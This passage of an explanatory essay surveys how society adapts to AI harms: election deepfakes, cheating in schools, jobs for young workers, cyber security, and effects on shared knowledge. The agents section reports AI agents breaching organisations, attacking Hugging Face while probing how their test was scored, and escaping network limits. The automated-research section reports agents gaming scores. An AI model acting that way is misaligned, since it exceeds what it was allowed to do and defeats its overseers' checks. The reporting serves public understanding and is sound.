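| Jobs | November 2022 | Disputed | Very little | No, the gap for young workers has widened |
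| Cyber security | 2024–25 | 2025 | Faster repairs, restricted models | Unclear |
| Unauthorised agents | 2025–26 | Spring 2026 | Pauses and new safeguards | Too early to tell |

### Elections

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant who had hired him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. Nobody repeated the call, which is partly why it stood out.

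Many people had expected deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI, to do far more harm in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world. They judged that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that a video editor or voice actor could have made each of the other 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Fakes made without AI were also much more common, and one American count found seven times as many of them.

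Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the demand for fakes matters more than the supply. People mostly believe false stories that fit what they already think, and such stories don't need to be well made. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* that only a fraction of political deepfakes online are deceptive. But both studies rely on cases that somebody noticed, so they may miss the most convincing fakes.

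The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because by then the campaigns themselves were using AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted ads made or altered with AI.

| Count up to | AI ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | – | Under $50,000 |
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
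| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

The figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. They are undercounts because the project's staff found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. Michael Franz, the project's co-director, said in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the staff catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses of AI. Some of the growth may come from more thorough searching, but that can't account for most of an increase this large.

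The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee broadcast one of these ads, a realistic video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appearing to read out his old social media posts. Talarico had written the posts but never filmed the video. The words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

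Both men won. More than 90 percent of spending on AI ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Strategists from both parties told the broadcaster that the ads hadn't been decisive or memorable, partly because many were absurd. One showed El-Sayed and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking an ad was "so clearly fake", but couldn't recall anything else about it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites growing evidence that such ads can hurt the candidate who uses them.

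The result is still only weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because nobody can compare it with the same election run without them. If an ad persuaded one voter in a hundred to switch from the Democrat to the Republican, it would narrow the gap between them by two points. That could decide a close race, but nobody would notice it in a race that the Democrat won by six points instead of eight. The Democrats won by a landslide in 2026, as many polls had predicted, so most effects of this size would have gone unnoticed.

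If voters were protected mainly because the fakes looked fake, the protection won't last. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 people won't be able to tell real from fake. Scenes more elaborate than those Narayanan and Kapoor priced are also getting cheaper to make. A campaign ad maker quoted by IBTimes UK said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

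The most common legal response has been to require labels. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, counted more than 30 states with laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, but no federal law. Campaigns often left the labels out. In October only 27 percent of the ads Wesleyan had found carried a disclaimer, slightly less than in September. The "Celebrate 9/11" ad did carry one, so a label doesn't necessarily keep an ad from doing harm.

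In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. About 7.6 percent of the texts and 6.1 percent of the images seemed to be AI-generated, and the share rose over the period. Challengers used somewhat more AI content than incumbents. Only one website disclosed that it contained AI content, and none of the 505 suspected AI images examined on X had a label.

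The researchers then compared candidates in the same state before and after it passed a law, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Overall, the laws made no detectable difference. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI where a law applied, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the law was the reason. The overall result doesn't show that the laws failed either, because most of them cover only "materially deceptive" content and so allow a candidate to use a chatbot to write a page about farm policy. The study also left out video, where the worst deception is likely to be. It cites an experiment in which voters who saw a disclosure trusted the candidate less, which may be one reason labels are rare.

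AI companies have protected voters better against false text than against deepfakes. From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, put false claims about rigged machines and illegal voting to six chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six rejected the claims, even when pressed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found in September that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time. But every image, video and audio tool the Brennan Center tried produced convincing fakes, such as a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, including ones they had made.

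When the testers tried again in October, ChatGPT had improved and now drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Google's Gemini had got worse, because it no longer put a visible watermark on its images. Meta's tool produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. So a safeguard can disappear from one update to the next, and the public won't know unless somebody repeats the test.

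Foreign governments also tried using AI. OpenAI caught an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles by invented journalists in real news outlets. Most of the articles were about relations between the two countries rather than the election. CNA reports that three China-linked networks on X drew attention mostly from their own circles, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that distributing content is harder than producing it.

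Saifuddin Ahmed, a communications researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the greater danger is a slow loss of trust, because fakes also let people dismiss real evidence. Election results don't measure that loss. Sixty-one percent of Americans surveyed were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, but people could be that concerned even if deepfakes had no effect.

### Education

AI began to cause harm in schools almost as soon as it was able to. Students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT within weeks of its release. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later.

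Cheating was already common before ChatGPT, which makes the chatbot's effect on it hard to measure. Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford had surveyed American high-school students anonymously for years, and 60 to 70 percent admitted to cheating in some way in the past month. The figure was about the same in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Homework had also been losing its value before ChatGPT. Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang of Rutgers University compared students' homework and exam answers on the same material. The share of students who did worse on the exam than on the homework rose from 14 percent in 2008 to 55 percent in 2017, as it became easier to copy answers from the internet.

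University records show that cheating methods have changed. The Guardian asked British universities for their figures and found 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per thousand students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Ordinary plagiarism fell over the same period. These figures include only students who were caught, and markers may miss most AI cheating. In a 2024 study at the University of Reading, researchers secretly submitted answers written entirely by AI to take-home psychology exams, and markers failed to flag 94 percent of them. If markers everywhere caught only 6 percent, 5.1 proven cases per thousand would mean about 85 actual cases. That is a guess based on one department, but it shows that the official count could be far too low.

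Schools first hoped that software would identify AI-written work. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that recognised only 26 percent of AI-written text, and withdrew it after six months. In 2023 Stanford researchers tested seven other detectors on essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent as machine-written. Detectors have improved since, but falsely accused students were harmed while other people learned, much as the telephone operators were.

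Supervised exams, an old method, have worked better. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen by more than 30 percent that school year at Texas A&M, and by 80 percent over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Sydney now lets teachers forbid AI in supervised tests and lets students use it in all other assessments.

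The move to supervised, handwritten exams is the clearest adaptation in any of the five areas. It reduces the harm directly, because a chatbot is little use to a student writing by hand in front of an invigilator. The change took about three years, mostly because teachers tried easier remedies first. But a timed exam can't test whether someone can research a subject for two months, and some disabled students do worse in it.

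Protecting exams doesn't ensure that students learn, and learning is harder to measure. American eighth-graders' average score in the national reading test fell from 260 in 2022 to 258 in 2024. However, it had already fallen by eight points between 2013 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the pandemic closed many of their schools. The latest drop could be due to AI, phones, missed lessons or all three. Experiments can separate these causes for a few hundred pupils at a time, but no country tracks which children use AI, what they use it for and how well they manage without it.

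### Jobs

The best data on employment come from ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records of millions of workers up to June 2026. It compared how employment had changed since late 2022 in occupations more and less exposed to AI, measured by how much of the work AI could do, separately for each age group. It found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap for young workers was 13 percent in the paper's first version, in August 2025, and has widened steadily since.

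A gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. If employment of young people rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed work and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed work, the gap would be 19 percent, but employment in exposed work would have fallen by only 11 percent. Much of that fall can come from firms hiring fewer beginners.

Economists disagree about why hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has weakened. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. The Federal Reserve began to raise them in March 2022, and higher rates hit technology firms hard because they borrow against distant profits. The timing supports this explanation. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies found the hiring of exposed young workers weakening from 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that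 year. But the payroll study compares workers within the same company, which accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm. Young workers also lost ground in customer service, which many firms outside technology need.

Others blame remote work. Most jobs exposed to AI are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home, but beginners are harder to train remotely, which gives firms less reason to hire them. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at one large company. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings a few minutes apart. Engineers who sat with their whole team got about a fifth more comments on their code, and this advantage disappeared when everyone went home in 2020. Remote work explains customer service better than interest rates do. But the amount of remote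 work in the United States has hardly changed since 2023, while the gap has kept growing, so remote work probably isn't the whole explanation.

These comparisons are all correlational, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* makes the same point about the field in general. No experiment has given AI to some firms and withheld it from others for long enough to compare whom they hire.

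A separate analysis by Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates. Both findings can be true. If a thousand graduates who would have become programmers become teachers and estate agents instead, employment in programming falls and unemployment stays the same. That would be a fairly gentle way for an occupation to shrink, since nobody has to change jobs in mid-career. It would also reverse the telephone operators' experience, because experienced workers now seem to be safe and the people affected are those trying to enter the occupation. Whether they are worse off depends on how the jobs they took compare with the ones they missed. The unemployment rate doesn't measure that, and finding out will take some years of earnings data.

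The gap is growing, and governments have done little about it beyond trying to measure it. In March 2025, New York State added a question to the form that companies must file before large layoffs, asking whether automation was one of the reasons. In the first few months, no company said yes. Perhaps none had replaced anyone with AI, but companies have little to gain from admitting it. The question also misses the most likely form of harm, which is companies not hiring beginners, because they only have to file the form for layoffs.

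### Cyber security

AI became useful for attacking and defending computers within a year or two of becoming useful for writing code. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of 63 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

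In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude that September to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

By 2026 the leading companies thought their models too dangerous to release in full. In April Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and offered it first to large software companies so they could repair their products. This was meant to create an adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a capability at the frontier and its wide availability. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At the time, software makers had fully repaired fewer than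 1 percent of these flaws. In September OpenAI rated Astra its first model with "Critical" ability in cyber security, according to its *Path to Astra*, and limited the full version to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company also gave American election officials free access to models for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

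Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they also fix them faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has measured the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw.

| Flaws first exploited in | Average time to attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–21 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

Verizon, an American telecoms company, found in its 2025 report that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair serious flaws in devices such as firewalls, and never fully repaired almost half of them. The two companies counted different flaws, so one can't subtract one figure from the other. Still, an organisation that took a month to repair a flaw was usually ahead of its attackers in 2018 and usually weeks behind them by 2023.

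Most of that change happened before AI could have had much to do with it. Attackers were already getting faster, so any later rise in attacks is harder to blame on AI. It also means AI arrived when defenders had no time to spare.

Cybercrime losses have fallen by one measure and risen by another. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that victims paid ransomware gangs $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Police had broken up two of the largest gangs, and more victims had backups and refused to pay. Society adapted in these ways while AI was improving quickly. But the internet crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion. Neither figure separates crimes that used AI from crimes that didn't.

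The same problem affects the wave of incidents in the autumn of 2026. In a newsletter from late that year, Zvi Mowshowitz reported another weekly rise in failures of computer systems. He noted, with obvious suspicion, that in most cases the companies said there had been no cyberattack. They said instead that AI traffic had overloaded the system, or that it had crashed because they had to install fixes in a hurry.

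Both explanations are plausible. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, without any attacker or AI. If software makers now have to issue thousands of repairs at short notice, some will go wrong. Such failures would result from adapting to AI rather than from an attack by it. However, a company that has been hacked has good reasons to call the failure an overload, since a breach can bring lawsuits and fines.

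An outsider usually can't tell whether attackers used AI, because a break-in looks much the same either way. Anthropic could describe the Chinese operation in detail because the attackers had used its own model and it had records of what they typed. Nobody has such records when attackers run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on their own machines. So the incidents of autumn 2026 can't yet be attributed to AI, nor are they evidence that AI was harmless. Settling the question would take independent investigators with access to the affected companies' records, and most countries have no equivalent of the NTSB for computers.

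### AI agents acting without authorisation

Agents have also done harm that nobody asked them to do. The main cases of 2026 are recent, but their dates are known well enough to calculate how long people took to notice them.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone found or reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic discloses it on 30 July | About three months or more |
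| Agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government learns of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traces it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent bypasses network limits | 20 September | OpenAI has reported it by 25 September | 5 days at most |

The delays measure different things. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents had done. Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In the Australian case, the government took 84 days to hear about it, and someone else may already have known for weeks by then.

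Either kind of delay can do damage. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what was taken, warn patients or close the security gap. For comparison, California requires frontier model developers to report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, though the law wouldn't have required anyone to tell Australia. Models also improve during the delay. If their time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 60 percent in 84 days.

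No criminal was directing the agents in the Hugging Face case. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models broke into the three organisations during security tests that had been set up wrongly. In both cases the developers believed the exercise was contained.

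The laboratories responded much faster than carmakers or steamboat owners did. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

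These measures didn't prevent the next incident, on 20 September, when an agent got round its network limits about three weeks after OpenAI had resumed its largest run. OpenAI stopped the affected training, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where these involved tools. The Press Trust of India links this pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press links it to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

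Withholding a finished model is the strongest of these responses, because it cost OpenAI money and kept a known fault away from the public. Altman's demand for a safety case also implies this kind of decision. But the delay was short. By Mowshowitz's late-2026 newsletter, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside evaluators had begun working inside the company.

The falling delays in the table are probably partly a sign of learning, since OpenAI was looking for such behaviour after July. But the table can only include incidents that someone found. An agent that slipped out in October and went unnoticed until the following spring would also belong in it, with a much longer delay.

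A rate would be better evidence than a list. The nearest thing to one comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose results The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute gave models a security task in a simulated network and recorded how often they attacked targets outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were switched off for the test, so customers wouldn't see rates like these. Part of the rise may also come from skill, because a weaker model may try the same thing and fail, but the newer model still did unauthorised harm in the simulation more than four times as often. The institute could repeat the test on GPT-6.2 Astra to see whether the changes OpenAI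 made in the autumn have lowered the rate.

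## Does AI strengthen or weaken society's ability to learn?

When an institute tests each new model the same way, it adds to public knowledge of AI, and optimists are counting on this kind of learning to continue. Most earlier technologies gave people something new to learn about. The printing press and the internet also changed how knowledge spreads, but people still had to find things out themselves. AI can find things out, give advice and do the work, so it may change collective learning itself.

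In theory, AI could either strengthen or weaken society's ability to learn. In Rogers' model, copying only helps while enough others still learn first-hand, and chatbots make copying easier. But AI can also make first-hand learning easier and more accurate, which benefits the whole population.

### What Go players learned from a program

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Other programs stronger than any human followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a later program that also plays better than any human, chose its own move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after its move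 and after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance and the human's 49, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, moves that created a previously unrecorded sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards they scored only about 0.1 points lower, even though the other moves had also improved by 0.6 points.

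Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, when almost every position is new to the players, and replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, but after 66 years of little change, the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

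Mowshowitz used chess to argue that people eventually add nothing to a program's play. The Go records show that people can still learn from such a program. However, Go players learn under unusually good conditions. They can't consult a program during a tournament game, so they have to develop the skill themselves. They find out within hours whether they won, and rivals can study the published record of the game.

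### AI agents as researchers

AI could also add to society's knowledge by doing research, including research on making AI safer. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small open-weight models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), deception, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

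Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten faults in a model for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then posted the result to a forum where the other agents could build on it. The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had not seen. But they did not eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, they closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

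The study also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

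The agents seemed to benefit from pooling knowledge, much as people do. Without the forum, they closed 17 percent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23. Without the initial literature review, they closed 21 percent instead of 29. These figures come from single runs, so they are only suggestive. Much of the pooled knowledge came from people, since 98 percent of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on one published approach.

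Agents did much worse on questions that had no score, such as the two mentioned earlier from unpublished papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the researchers' own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. One reviewer wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when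 they should have started again, and they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Agents can search quickly for a better method once people have built a good test, but they judge their own work poorly when no test exists. People already knew about the ten faults, so they could build tests for them. Agents will therefore help most with known mistakes, but a society adapting to AI also has to discover mistakes that nobody has thought to test for.

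Flawed research that looks sound could be worse than no research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. This could happen even if no agent intended to deceive anyone, but some agents do cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

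### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* explains that finding more adenomas lowers the risk of cancer and death. It adds that AI helped doctors find more in randomised trials, but that recent studies of everyday practice cast doubt on the benefit.

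*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had begun using it. In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the next three months, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, which is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a plausible range of about two to ten.

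Patients were not randomly assigned, so the second group may have been healthier, or something else may have changed at the centres. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way. Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study covered only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

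A randomised experiment on programmers provides better evidence about learning. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it. Those given the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent. The assistant had saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

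The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did well, while those who let it write everything did badly. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with. The experiment also tested only one library in one short session, and it can't show whether the gap would last or whether people will still need the skill.

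Experiments like this one measure learning in small groups, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but do not show what those people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that neither can show whether AI is eroding skills across a society, and the paper does not claim that it is. The same evidence is missing for the earlier worry about students who use chatbots.

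### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask each other questions and anyone can read the answers. It was one of the largest stores of practical knowledge volunteers had ever built. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the monthly number of new questions.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
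| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions, and PPC Land (2026) gives somewhat lower figures for some recent months. Either way, the monthly number of questions has fallen by more than 99 percent since ChatGPT came out.

Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. Yearly questions fell from 2.2 million in 2016 to 1.3 million in 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile treatment. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older trend. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow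 had fallen by 25 percent relative to these sites.

They consider 25 percent a minimum, because some people on the other sites were using ChatGPT too. But ChatGPT did not directly cause the whole decline since then. When fewer people visit a site, fewer are there to answer questions, which gives others another reason to stop asking.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experts cut back on posting as much as novices, and that the posts people stopped writing were not noticeably worse than the rest. So chatbots replaced more than repetitive beginners' questions, whose loss might not matter much. Over three years, however, easy questions disappeared fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that basic questions fell from 33 to 7 percent of questions about Python, a popular programming language, while advanced ones rose from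 15 to 54 percent.

On a rough estimate, programmers published fewer advanced questions even though the advanced share rose. Han and colleagues also estimate that by November 2025 questions about 30 languages, including Python, were 80 percent below their earlier trend. That is 20 questions for every 100 that people would once have asked. If the Python shares apply to all 30 languages, about 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with 15 of the earlier 100, and only one was basic, compared with 33.

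Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the site's head of community replied in October 2026 that the gloomy predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This is a fair point, since the site still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and AI models learned from many of them. But old answers slowly become useless as programming tools change. A programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot has no need to publish the solution, and the next person has to solve it again.

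A company that runs a chatbot may be able to learn from its users' conversations. Knowledge would then still accumulate, but inside privately owned models, where outsiders can't read, correct or freely build on it. Sharma, a researcher, told Knowledge at Wharton that AI systems still need new human data and are "thinning the source that created them".

Programmers also seem to learn less from each other directly. In a survey described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that when they work with AI, they search forums much less, talk problems through with colleagues less, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported no real change in how much they find and fix bugs. These are their own impressions, which can be wrong.

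### A model of knowledge collapse

In February 2026, three MIT researchers turned this worry into a mathematical model. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the idea that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of stocks and bonds but also has to know how much risk she can afford (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). The model assumes that the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more when a person has more of the other.

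Some of what people learn spreads to others. An investor who studies bonds for her own sake may explain them to a friend or correct a mistake online. When people decide how hard to study, they ignore most of the benefit from these spillovers, so they study less than would be best for the group.

AI agents then start to give good personal advice, so people rationally study less. At first they make better decisions with less work. But they also contribute less to general knowledge. As that knowledge shrinks, studying one's own situation becomes less worthwhile, so people study even less. If people's effort responds strongly enough to AI, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

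A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 10 percent of a profession's shared knowledge becomes outdated each year, and its members normally learn just enough to replace it. Let *K* be the amount of shared knowledge, starting at 1, and *e* the members' effort, where 1 is the normal level. Then

*K*<sub>next year</sub> = 0.9*K* + 0.1*e*.

AI now cuts effort to 0.4. If effort stayed there, shared knowledge would shrink until it levelled off at 0.4. But if members also studied less as shared knowledge declined, so that *e* = 0.4*K*, then each year they would lose 10 percent of what remained and replace only 4 percent. Knowledge would keep falling by 6 percent a year, leaving 29 percent after twenty years.

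More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. In the full model, welfare is highest at some middle level of accuracy, so Stone Center describes a two-phase remedy. Governments would first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that people could rebuild their shared knowledge, and then permanently cap the agents' accuracy.

Better ways of pooling what people learn would also help, without that drawback. In the simplified version, they could stop the decline if they made each hour of study add at least two and a half times as much to shared knowledge.

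### Replies to the model

The model is a warning about what could happen, and its forecast depends on quantities nobody knows. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) lists five objections, the most important being that no one has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. In the simplified version, the strength of that response determines whether some knowledge is lost or all of it. The Stack Overflow figures show that people are sharing less, but don't measure how much less they learn.

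The reply also objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Go is a good counterexample, since programs discovered strong ways to play that professionals then learned from. The automated safety research also supports the objection, because its agents wrote up their methods for people to read. But someone still has to understand and check such discoveries before they become part of what a society knows.

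The reply also objects to the fixed division between types of knowledge and points to the long history of similar alarms. The second objection is weak, like Dossier's list of panics, because earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false. The reply is more persuasive when it calls the proposed remedy politically unrealistic. A government would have to persuade voters to accept worse advice today to preserve knowledge that others might otherwise lose later, and users could switch to foreign models or run open-weight ones themselves.

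In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who all choose the same effort, and that generations never overlap. Real societies have enthusiasts who study regardless of what AI can do, and older people who teach the young. Both could preserve knowledge through a period when most people stopped studying.

The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when their elders died before passing on the skill of building it. A profession can lose skills the same way if young people don't join while its experts are still there. Weak hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI would therefore matter even if they all found equally well-paid work elsewhere.

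The economist Thiemo Fetzer is more sympathetic. In discussing the paper, he says that when AI gives people an answer without effort, they have less reason to retrace the steps that first led to it. Those steps often matter when conditions change, because a person who knows why a method works can tell when it will stop working.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model in which AI summarises people's beliefs and then learns from the beliefs it has influenced. In this model, a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve what people learn, and several specialised systems do better than a single general one. This suggests that a society could share answers faster and still become collectively less accurate.

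### Practice, publication and checking

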